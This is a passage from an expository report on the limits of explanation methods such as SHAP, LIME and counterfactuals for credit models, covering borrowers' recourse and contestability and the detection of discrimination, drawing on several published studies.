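Suppose an applicant to the small lender from the previous section knows only that there are four kinds of applicant, equally common in the comparison group, and that their own risk is 0.60. The applicant then learns that debt and the missed payment each have a SHAP value of 0.1625. Because the values are equal, people with only high debt must have the same risk as people with only a missed payment. Because the values sum to 0.325, the group's average risk must be 0.275, so the three unknown risks must add up to 0.50. These facts narrow down the three risks but don't determine them. The true risks fit, at 0.10 for people with neither problem and 0.20 for people with only one, but so would a strange model that gave people with neither problem a risk of 0.50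 and people with only one a risk of zero.

Real models usually have inputs that vary continuously, and far more freedom. Günther and colleagues prove the following for such inputs:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope, and the speed at which it changes, are both limited |
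| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |

The proofs all rely on the fact that a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the explanation in one tiny region and do anything elsewhere. If a function is differentiable, meaning its graph has a slope at every point, we can bend it very close to the refused applicant to give it the reported gradient at that point, without changing its output for any finite set of other applicants. Limiting the slope is not enough to prevent this, because the slope can still reverse within an arbitrarily short distance.

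The gradient guarantees nothing about the effect of a change in income, however small, unless there is a limit on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose that at the applicant's present income, risk falls by 0.02 per additional 1,000 euros, and that this slope changes by at most 0.002 for each 1,000 euros. Then earning 5,000 euros more must lower the risk by at least 0.02 × 5 − 0.002 × 5² / 2 = 0.075. For an increase of 20,000 euros, the guaranteed reduction is zero.

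A counterfactual shows the model's decision for one altered application. Even if an applicant would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income, an arbitrary function could still refuse them with 10,100 euros more. If the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in input, we can rule this out when the lender also reports a score far enough below the limit at the counterfactual. For example, if the risk score there is 0.33, the limit is 0.35, and risk can change by at most 0.01 per 1,000 euros, the model must also approve any income within 2,000 euros of the counterfactual.

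The nearest counterfactual is informative even for arbitrary functions and trees, because no smaller change would have altered the decision. Practical search methods do not guarantee that they find the nearest one. Perfect anchors are similarly informative, because a rule with 100% precision fixes the decision for everyone it covers. The usual threshold of 95% allows exceptions, and a deep tree can place them around any particular people the rule covers.

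The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one input value with the applicant. A decision tree divides applicants into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each extra level of questions allows smaller groups. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of any finite number of other people in a separate group, with income and age ranges too narrow to include the applicant's exact values. It can then give each of these groups any output without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with at most three levels has at most eight groups, so fitting some cases restricts its outputs for the rest.

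Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explained cases, with a small restriction for anchors, so an examiner who averages thousands of SHAP explanations still cannot rule out an awkward model with certainty. Their definition does not cover whether such a model has become improbable, a question they leave to future research. A true statement about one exact application also does not count under the definition, because a random sample of continuous inputs will never contain that application. The counterfactual may still be useful to a refused borrower who can resubmit with 10,000 euros more.

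### The Bilodeau theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for a specific task, in which a user sees an attribution for income and has to decide whether a little more income would raise or lower the model's output. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this output and the comparison group's average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

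Let specificity be the user's success rate when the output really rises with income, and sensitivity the success rate when it falls, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss also achieves this, with 0.5 for each, and so does always answering "rises", with 1 and 0. The theorem assumes that the comparison group includes people whose income is outside the range being considered, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can reproduce.

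A positive SHAP value does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. If income is a model's only input, its SHAP value is the model's output for the applicant minus the group's average output. Neither number depends on whether the output is rising or falling at the applicant's income. With more inputs, one can still construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen attribution, by adjusting the model's outputs further away. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a family of simple polynomials with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

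*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that linear attributions fail when inputs are correlated, even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones.

Plain gradients do better in this setting. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient correctly distinguishes inputs that matter from those that don't when the change is small enough. This is compatible with the result of Günther and colleagues, which concerns other applicants rather than vanishingly small changes to one application.

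A user with query access can test whether a model depends on income by changing the income and checking whether the output changes, without using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries such a test needs for ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect a dependence of the chosen size more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. An auditor with access to the system can feasibly send that many, but a refused applicant usually can't send any.

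### Replies to the theorems

Training tends to produce particular kinds of functions, so deployed models are not arbitrary ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) provides some support for this. It scored SHAP's faithfulness on sets of similarly accurate trained models, using a scale on which random attributions get about 0. The average was about 0.62 for models of Californian house prices, but only about 0.3 for models of wine quality, which have 11 correlated chemical inputs.

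Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the explanations showed if increasing an input would raise the output, and if changing it mattered much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. Trained models can be regular enough for an explanation to help, but the examiner cannot know beforehand which method will work on which model.

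Limiting a model's complexity does not guarantee that an explanation will reveal much about it. Credit models often add up the outputs of hundreds of shallow decision trees. A sum of 500 trees with three levels each is equivalent to one tree with up to 1,500 levels. SHAP is informative for trees of any limited depth, but a limit of 1,500 levels could rule out very little. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and their definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals.

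Operators could instead publish explanations with stability bounds, such as the limits on curvature and on the change in risk in the examples above. Günther and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information. The operator would have to establish the bound, which is easy for a small tree and difficult for a large network. The recipient would also have to trust the bound, and an operator that wants to mislead could misreport it as well as the explanation.

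Exploratory use requires much less of an explanation. A developer who sees a high attribution for postcode can query the model, examine the data and discard the idea if it is wrong, so a misleading explanation wastes some time. Ragodos and colleagues recommend the same role in business research, where explanations may suggest hypotheses for a separate study to test. The theorems matter most when the explanation is the only evidence the recipient will get, as it often is for a refused borrower.

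### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's examples of misleading explanations include ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS and heat maps, which show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one photograph of a dog, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

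The results on informativeness support Rudin's position. Publishing a complete readable model narrows the possible models to one, which no summary of a single decision can do. Readability also helps the people who build the model. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. For predicting rearrest, Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS.

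However, *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that outperformed simpler readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. Simpler models often lose only a little accuracy on tabular data, as the credit results in the first section also suggest, but an operator has to measure the loss for the task at hand.

Models that count as readable can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that the graphs for pairs of inputs in explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricted these graphs to simple shapes and got nearly the same accuracy on six datasets. Günther and colleagues found a similar problem in theory, where SHAP recovers the contribution of each curve in an additive model exactly, up to a constant, but is uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged.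 An applicant who receives only their own contributions from such a model learns nothing certain about how it would score anyone with a different income. A readable model mainly helps people who can see all of it, and a lender may keep even a simple formula secret.

Post-hoc methods work on models already in use. This is useful because an auditor usually cannot choose which model the operator runs, and for images and text there may be no readable model of comparable accuracy. These reasons do not justify a lender choosing a black box when a readable model would do as well.

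Rudin proposed, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible to prove, because someone might always find a better readable model. A more practical rule would require the deployer to test several readable models on the same data and publish the difference in accuracy. This comparison takes little effort for credit data in tables, and the evidence so far suggests that many black boxes would be hard to justify.

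## Can an explanation tell a refused borrower why, and whether the refusal was wrong?

A US lender that refuses a credit application must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the main reasons. Regulators discourage lenders from giving more than four, while the model behind the refusal may have hundreds of inputs. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe how lenders choose the reasons. The lender identifies the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk, then matches them to reason codes, which are short phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Both steps involve choices that the applicant does not see.

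### From a score to four reasons

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.20. One applicant has a risk of 0.38, while the average in the comparison group is 0.15. SHAP divides the difference of 0.23 as follows:

| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Card balances close to their limits | +0.07 |
| Several recent credit applications | +0.06 |
| Short credit history | +0.05 |
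| Large loan requested | +0.04 |
| Mortgage payment 30 days late | +0.03 |
| Mortgage payment 60 days late | +0.03 |
| Mortgage payment 90 days late | +0.03 |
| Many years in the same job | −0.08 |

A lender that picks the four highest values will list the card balances, the recent applications, the short credit history and the size of the loan. It will leave out the late mortgage payments, although together they added 0.09, more than anything else. If the lender groups related inputs before ranking them, late payments move to the top and loan size drops off the list. A lender that ranks the values by size and ignores their sign will give the applicant's long employment as the first reason for refusal, even though it lowered the risk.

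The reasons a lender gives also depend on the comparison group. According to Blattner and Spiess, US guidance lets lenders compare the applicant either with the average applicant or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Some refusals come from a fixed rule outside the model, such as never lending to anyone with a recorded bankruptcy, and an attribution of the model's score cannot reveal that rule. The wording of the reasons also leaves out detail, so an applicant who reads only "Length of employment" has to guess how long would have been enough.

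### Testing the stated reasons

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, to test tools that lenders can buy for this purpose. They used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, and trained models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while XGBoost and a larger neural network used all 652.

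XGBoost ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression. This gap is much wider than the one on Lending Club loans, but the logistic regression had far fewer inputs. None of the study's own four models was an explainable boosting machine.

Five of the project's seven vendors supplied reasons for refusals. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Each tool had to name four inputs for each of 3,000 applicants whose risk, as estimated by XGBoost, was above the 10% limit for approval.

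Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. In the perturbation test, they moved the four inputs in the applicant's favour where possible and recalculated the risk. They repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

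| How the tool chose four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Applicants approved after changes, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

If the reasons given for a refusal are good, few neighbours should be approved, and the changes should lead to many approvals. On the complex models, tools that picked the highest positive SHAP values did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better than chance. SHAP tools that ignored the sign were in between, with 15% to 24% of neighbours approved. On the logistic regression, LIME did best in the perturbation test, perhaps because its linear approximation suits that kind of model.

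The neighbour test would be weak evidence by itself. Four inputs that pick out risky people would pass it even if the model relied on other inputs correlated with them. The perturbation test deals with this problem, because changing the inputs chosen by positive SHAP values lowered the risk more than changing their closest correlates did. However, only 13% of applicants crossed the limit, so the four reasons were relevant to the refusals but in most cases were only part of the explanation.

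The study did not test the wording of notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could translate those inputs into reason codes.

### How far the tools agreed

Suppose two lenders use the same complex model but different explanation tools, both based on positive SHAP values. If each lender gives a refused applicant four inputs, an average of 1.79 would be the same. With two LIME tools, the average would be only 0.31. For the logistic regression, the averages were 2.38 with SHAP and 1.14 with LIME.

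Blattner and Spiess report that grouping related inputs removes much of the disagreement between the better tools. Their figures support this mainly for very broad groups. With 14 groups for kinds of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, the overlap between the SHAP tools rose only from 1.79 to 2.25. With four groups for types of loan, it rose to 3.10. But the same four groups also raised the overlap between LIME tools from 0.31 to 2.41, even though LIME did little better than chance on these models. Agreement between broadly worded notices is therefore poor evidence that the reasons are right.

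Only a quarter of the reasons produced by the SHAP tools were the same for the logistic regression and XGBoost. As with retrained models, this mismatch is not necessarily an error, because the two models may have relied on different inputs.

### From reasons to remedies

Vendors also had to find a way for each refused applicant to qualify within 12 months, ideally by changing no more than four inputs. Blattner and Spiess told the vendors which inputs a person can change and how much each usually changes in a year.

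| Model | Applicants the model would then approve | Average number of changes | Changes outside the range seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 8 | 27% |
| Small neural network | 66% | 7 | 32% |
| XGBoost | 36% | 62 | 25% |
| Large neural network | 27% | 137 | 43% |

One tool found changes that would lead to approval for 98% of the applicants scored by the XGBoost model, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. For 37% of the applicants scored by that model, the advice involved none of the inputs given as reasons for refusal. Some applicants were so far above the limit that no realistic advice could have helped them. The test also treated inputs separately, whereas paying off a credit card changes several at once, so it may have made approval look harder than it is.

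Lenders faced a similar problem when they tried to make the models fairer. US lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the same business purpose with smaller differences between groups. Traditionally, they find the inputs that contribute most to a difference and remove or modify them. Some vendors did this, while others automated the search. One automated method, joint optimisation, trains the model for both accuracy and small group differences. Another, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to measure the differences each version produces and feeds the result back into training.

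With a limit of 20%, XGBoost approved about 56% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses. Three automated searches found models that raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points. These models also approved more people who went on to default. Removing individual inputs from XGBoost either narrowed the gap in approval rates but made the model much less accurate, or reduced accuracy without making the model fairer.

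The automated searches still did better when the researchers changed the mix of applicants. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggests that this was because they assessed more inputs together. The comparison does not rule out better results from more skilful uses of explanations, since the vendors who relied on them mostly just removed the inputs at the top of the list.

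### Recourse and contestability

A borrower's credit file might contain a missed payment by someone else with the same name. A notice giving "missed payment" as the reason for refusal would accurately describe the model's decision. Advice to wait until the entry expires might even lead to a loan in a few years, but the borrower needs the lender to correct the file and reconsider now.

Recourse is what a person could change to get a different decision next time. Contestability is a person's ability to show that the decision was mistaken and have it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a person seeking recourse accepts that the lender judged them correctly, while a person contesting the decision believes they would have repaid.

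Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse is cooperative, whereas contestability is adversarial because a lender may lose trust or face legal claims if applicants discover its errors.

### What makes a refusal wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways in which a decision can be correct. Applied to a loan, with τ as the lender's limit:

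- A refusal is normatively correct if the borrower would in fact have defaulted.
- A refusal is epistemically correct if p(x) > τ, where x stands for the borrower's true details and p(x) is the true probability of default for people with those details.

The lender knows neither of these for certain. It refuses when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the lender has on file. The refusal can therefore be epistemically wrong because the model, the file, or both are inaccurate.

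A refusal can also be correct given the available evidence but normatively wrong. Suppose 100 applicants share the same details, their true default risk is 30%, and the lender's limit is 20%. The lender is correct by its own standard to refuse all of them, even though about 70 would have repaid. "Correct" here means consistent with the lender's own aims and tolerance for risk, and does not imply that the limit is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues choose this standard because borrowers settle most disputes by negotiating with the lender, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own principles.

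### Errors somewhere nearby

An explanation that conflicts with common sense seems to offer grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data, and it refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also indicated that a larger loan improved the applicant's chances.

Borrowing 38 more seems unlikely to make someone a better risk. If both applications deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the lender should refuse both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual combined with a sound intuition of this kind shows that the model decides wrongly somewhere close to the applicant, but not that the applicant's own refusal was wrong. To show that, the applicant would need separate evidence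 that approving the larger loan was right.

LIME provides even weaker grounds. Suppose a borrower's true risk of default equals their debt ratio x, and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5. For ratios above 0.5, a faulty model computes the risk as 2 − 2x. A borrower with a ratio of 0.6 gets a predicted risk of 0.8, and LIME correctly reports that more debt would lower the model's estimate. The model is wrong about the effect of debt, but the borrower's true risk is 0.6, so the refusal is still right. The model also rightly refuses everyone else with a ratio between 0.5 and 0.7. A conflict between LIME and common sense shows at most that some nearby estimates are inaccurate, and only if LIME's linear approximation fits the model closely enough.

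For anchors, the relevant intuition is that certain facts are enough to deserve a loan. A smaller tree trained on the German data refused everyone in certain current-account categories who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with an assumed rule that people in certain savings categories deserve such a loan. Ten people in the training data met both conditions. If the assumed rule is sound, the model is wrong to refuse them. A refused applicant covered by the rule would then have a good case, but the anchor would add nothing to it. The comparison does not help refused applicants whom the rule does not cover.

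### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that concern the applicant's own case.

**Predictive multiplicity** means that equally good models lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose a lender trains five models on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and all are equally accurate on held-back loans. For one applicant, they predict risks of 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.27. With a limit of 0.20, the lender would approve the loan using three of the models and refuse it using the other two. The lender happens to use the model that gives 0.23, so it refuses the loan.

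If approval is the correct decision, two of the five models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, three are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of deciding this case wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

This probability describes the process of picking a model, so the refusal itself doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender picked a model that got it right. The applicant can still show that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its model, it has as much evidence for approval as for refusal.

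Agreement among the models would not prove the refusal right, since they could all have learned the same error from the same data. The result also depends on how the lender assembles the models. Small sets tend to give estimates of disagreement that are too low, and a set of one model always gives zero. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random and without regard to the applicant's details, which would stop a lender from selecting models that agree with its decision. The applicant cannot produce this evidence alone, because it requires the lender's data and training process.

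**Incorrect feature values** are errors in the applicant's file. In the earlier two-input example, the applicant had high debt and a missed payment, so the model estimated a risk of 0.60, above the limit of 0.35. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the corrected estimate is 0.20 and the lender should approve the loan. This assumes that the model is right about people with the corrected details, which a lender can hardly deny while continuing to use it. An applicant needs to see the data on file and learn what the model would decide with the correct data.

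**Overruling evidence** consists of relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts, and a refused borrower might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The refusal may have been correct given the model's inputs, but wrong once the lender considers the new fact.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that, for ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The claim is true when the limit is 0.5, but it can fail for other limits. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to a model and 10 of them will default. With a limit of 0.20, the lender approves everyone and makes 10 mistakes. New evidence shows that 60 applicants have no risk of default and 40 have a risk of 0.25. The lender refuses those 40, of whom 30 would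 have repaid, so its mistakes rise to 30.

The evidence is still worth having. A limit of 0.20 makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and at that ratio the evidence cuts the total cost from 40 to 30. In practice, though, the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the borrower has to argue that it matters, and will naturally mention only facts that help.

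### Counterfactuals for borrowers

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions and get better ones in future. Counterfactuals are easy to understand and easy for a lender to generate.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that counterfactuals are less straightforward than they look. They direct the same criticism at the short lists of reasons on US credit notices, and identify four assumptions:

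- Changes in inputs correspond to actions people can take. A borrower who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, which may count against them.
- The training data show how to compare changes in different inputs. The spread of incomes and savings in the data does not reveal which of the two a particular person could increase more easily.
- The inputs matter only for this decision. Moving house to improve a credit score would affect the rest of a person's life.
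- The model is stable over time, responds to each input in a consistent direction and gives only yes-or-no decisions. If the lender retrains its model, a borrower who followed the advice may still be refused.

A lender could give more useful advice if it knew more about the borrower's circumstances, but it would have to intrude on their private life to find out. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan call this the autonomy paradox, because the explanation is meant to respect people's freedom to run their own lives.

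Huang and Grote find further problems with using counterfactuals to contest decisions. One counterfactual will rarely both advise a person and provide evidence of discrimination, because advice has to concern things the person can change, and such evidence often concerns traits they can't. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to send can also leave out the damaging ones. Even an honest lender would have many counterfactuals to check, because a model might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man.

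Counterfactuals reveal other mistakes only by chance. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant refused because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would expose the error if it gave a required ratio that the applicant already met, but the bank might equally send one about savings, which would not. Showing the applicant the file would be simpler and more reliable.

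Despite these problems, Huang and Grote give counterfactuals a larger role in contesting decisions than Freiesleben and colleagues do, partly because they set a lower standard of proof. To trigger a review, Huang and Grote require only evidence that an error is a serious possibility, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. An odd counterfactual like the one about the German loan might meet the lower standard.

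The two papers also consider different complaints. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, such as discrimination, and focus on whether the lender judged the risk correctly. If an applicant would have got the loan had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the counterfactual reveals a fault in the decision on their application, whether or not they would have repaid. The argument about errors somewhere nearby does not apply to a complaint of discrimination.

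Huang and Grote propose letting people test several changes they choose themselves. An applicant who suspects they were turned down for a job because of a personality test could ask what would have happened with a higher score, and then with a different ethnicity. This would make it harder for the operator to select only convenient explanations. It would also let applicants use knowledge that only they have, such as a medical condition that might have affected their test.

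With unlimited queries, people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit, so applicants must choose their questions well. Many would not know which facts about themselves were relevant, so Huang and Grote also propose case workers with legal, statistical and professional knowledge to help them. They leave open how much an operator should have to spend on this.

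## Can explanations show that a model in use discriminates?

Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant who lives in one postcode and approves everyone else. If 80% of applicants in group X and 20% of those in group Y live in that postcode, the model approves 20% of X and 80% of Y, a ratio of 0.25. But group membership is not an input to the model, so its attribution is zero. A faithful explanation of any refusal would mention only the postcode.

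The conditional version of SHAP could still give group membership a nonzero value (−0.15 for a refused applicant from X, if the two groups are equally large), because membership predicts postcode. As in the moving-company example, this would not mean that the model takes membership as an input.

A model can also use a protected trait and still produce equal results. Suppose another lender's model requires an income of 25,000 euros from members of X and 30,000 euros from members of Y, and half of each group meets its requirement. The approval rate is 50% for both groups, so the ratio is 1. But the model rejects an applicant from Y with 27,000 euros whom it would have approved as a member of X. An examiner can prove this by changing only the group entry and resubmitting the application.

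"The model discriminates" can therefore mean several things, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model approves one group less often | Decisions, with each applicant's group |
| Among people who would have repaid, it refuses one group more often | Decisions, groups and repayment outcomes |
| It reads a protected trait | A decision that changes when only the trait changes |
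| It uses a proxy | Evidence that the model relies on an input, and data showing that this input predicts the trait |
| Certain inputs account for most of a gap between groups | Attributions averaged within each group |

Claims about approvals and errors need an outcome test. Explanations can help with other claims of discrimination, but a trait that doesn't change the decision on any application an examiner tries may still change decisions on others.

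### Outcome tests

The simplest outcome test compares approval rates. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which no group's approval rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. If the highest rate is 25%, every other group's rate should be at least 20%. The postcode model fails this test by a wide margin, because one group's approval rate is only a quarter of the highest group's.

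A raw comparison ignores real differences in people's ability to repay. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, wrote that US courts therefore generally expected plaintiffs in lending cases to compare qualified applicants. The result then depends on what the examiner holds equal. In the postcode example, the model refuses everyone in one postcode and approves everyone elsewhere, so comparing applicants from the same postcode shows no gap and hides the effect of postcode as a proxy.

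Other tests compare errors. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers, meaning those who would repay. Equalised odds also requires it to approve the same share of each group's bad borrowers. These standards can conflict with equal approval rates. If 50% of X and 80% of Y would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would make no errors in either group, but the ratio of their approval rates would be 0.625. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that when groups differ in this way, equal approval rates, equal error rates and risk scores that mean the same thing for each group cannot all hold at once. An examiner therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice.

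Lenders also lack some of the data that error tests need, because they never see whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants from X, and 36 of them repay. If none of the 60 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender approved everyone in the group who would repay. If all 60 would have repaid, it approved only 36 of 96, or 37.5%. The lender's records are consistent with any share from 37.5% to 100%. To narrow the range, the lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

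Every outcome test also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. According to Kumar and colleagues, US rules required mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex but barred most other lenders from asking. An exception allowed lenders to collect the information to test themselves. Few did so, possibly because they feared the results would support claims against them.

Regulators have worked around the gap by inferring race from surnames and addresses. This can distort the result when the model also uses addresses. If an examiner of the postcode model had only addresses, and assumed that everyone in the refused postcode belonged to X and everyone else to Y, the approval rates would appear to be 0% for X and 100% for Y, instead of 20% and 80%.

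### Proxies in models that omit the trait

A readable model can have the same problem as the postcode model. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) trained a logistic regression on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, leaving out sensitive inputs. The model approved a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic status, at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. Among good borrowers, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower.

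Someone could read every coefficient in this model and still miss the gap. The formula shows how each input changes the score, but the ratio also depends on how the inputs differ between groups.

A neural network trained on the same applications was more accurate, ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the regression, but its approval ratio was worse, at 0.58. Alcarva then tried reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others to weaken the link between group and outcome. This raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered ranking accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

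*Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a developer removes a protected trait. The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether people in US census surveys earned more than $50,000. One dataset covered the whole country in 1994, and the other two covered California and Louisiana in 2023. The researchers treated a prediction of high income as the favourable result.

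Removing sex from the inputs and retraining reduced the gap between men and women in Louisiana from 25.6 to 12.9 percentage points. In the 1994 data, the gap fell only from 16.5 to 15.2 points. SHAP and LIME showed that this was because marital status and relationship to others in the household, both closely correlated with sex, had become more influential. Removing race from the 1994 data barely changed the racial gap, which went from 9.9 to 10.2 points.

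Here the explanations identified likely proxies, which the outcome gap alone could not have revealed. But the correlations in the data were needed to show that marital status stood in for sex, because an attribution to marital status looks the same whether or not marital status is a proxy.

### Explanations as bias detectors

Papanikou and colleagues also tested whether explanations could detect the original gaps. They took people with favourable predictions, usually 100 from each group, and calculated how much the protected trait contributed to each prediction. They then compared the groups' average contributions.

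In the table below, positive numbers mean an advantage for men or white people. The last column is the original outcome gap minus the gap after the model was retrained without the trait.

| Trait and data | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in LIME contributions | Gap in SHAP contributions | Fall in outcome gap without the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, US 1994 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
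| Sex, California | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| Sex, Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Race, US 1994 | 0.099 | 0.002 | −0.092 | −0.003 |
| Race, California | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Race, Louisiana | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.106 |

Both methods gave their largest values for Louisiana, where the outcome gaps were also largest, but elsewhere they could mislead. An examiner who looked only at the SHAP contributions of race would have missed the gap of 13.7 percentage points in California and would have concluded that the 1994 model favoured Black people.

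Some of these mismatches are not errors, because a contribution from race reflects only the use of race itself, whereas the outcome gap also includes the effects of proxies. In California, removing race closed little of the gap, which fits the small contributions. For sex, the SHAP contributions rose and fell with the effect of removing sex from the model. The SHAP figure for race in 1994 is harder to explain, since removing race had hardly any effect. The sampling may partly explain it, because explaining only favourable predictions leaves out everyone the model turned down.

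The way an examiner combines explanations can also hide a bias. In the 1994 data, the sex input raised men's predictions and lowered women's by similar amounts. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged these contributions while ignoring their signs, sex looked equally important for both groups, and the averages no longer showed the disadvantage to women.

They also generated counterfactuals, which pointed to race more strongly. In the 1994 data, counterfactuals for Black people with unfavourable predictions changed race 66 percentage points more often than those for white people. However, the search could change any input and often changed several, so this doesn't show that race decided any particular case. A more direct test would change only race in each record and count how many predictions changed.

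Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations can be trusted "to some extent" for studying fairness. One reason is that replacing the inputs that the explanation methods ranked highest lowered the predictions more than replacing random inputs did. This supports the overall rankings but gives little evidence about differences between groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that most studies of the question have been qualitative and have covered only a few explanation methods.

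Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, examine what an auditor who can only query a model can miss. They focus on partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one input varies and the others keep their recorded values. Such a plot covers only the model's own inputs, so it may not reveal a proxy. Averaging can also hide an interaction. If ten more years of age raise men's chances of an interview by 5 percentage points and lower women's by 5, the plot for age is flat when the data contain equal numbers of men and women. Separate plots for each sex would show the difference.

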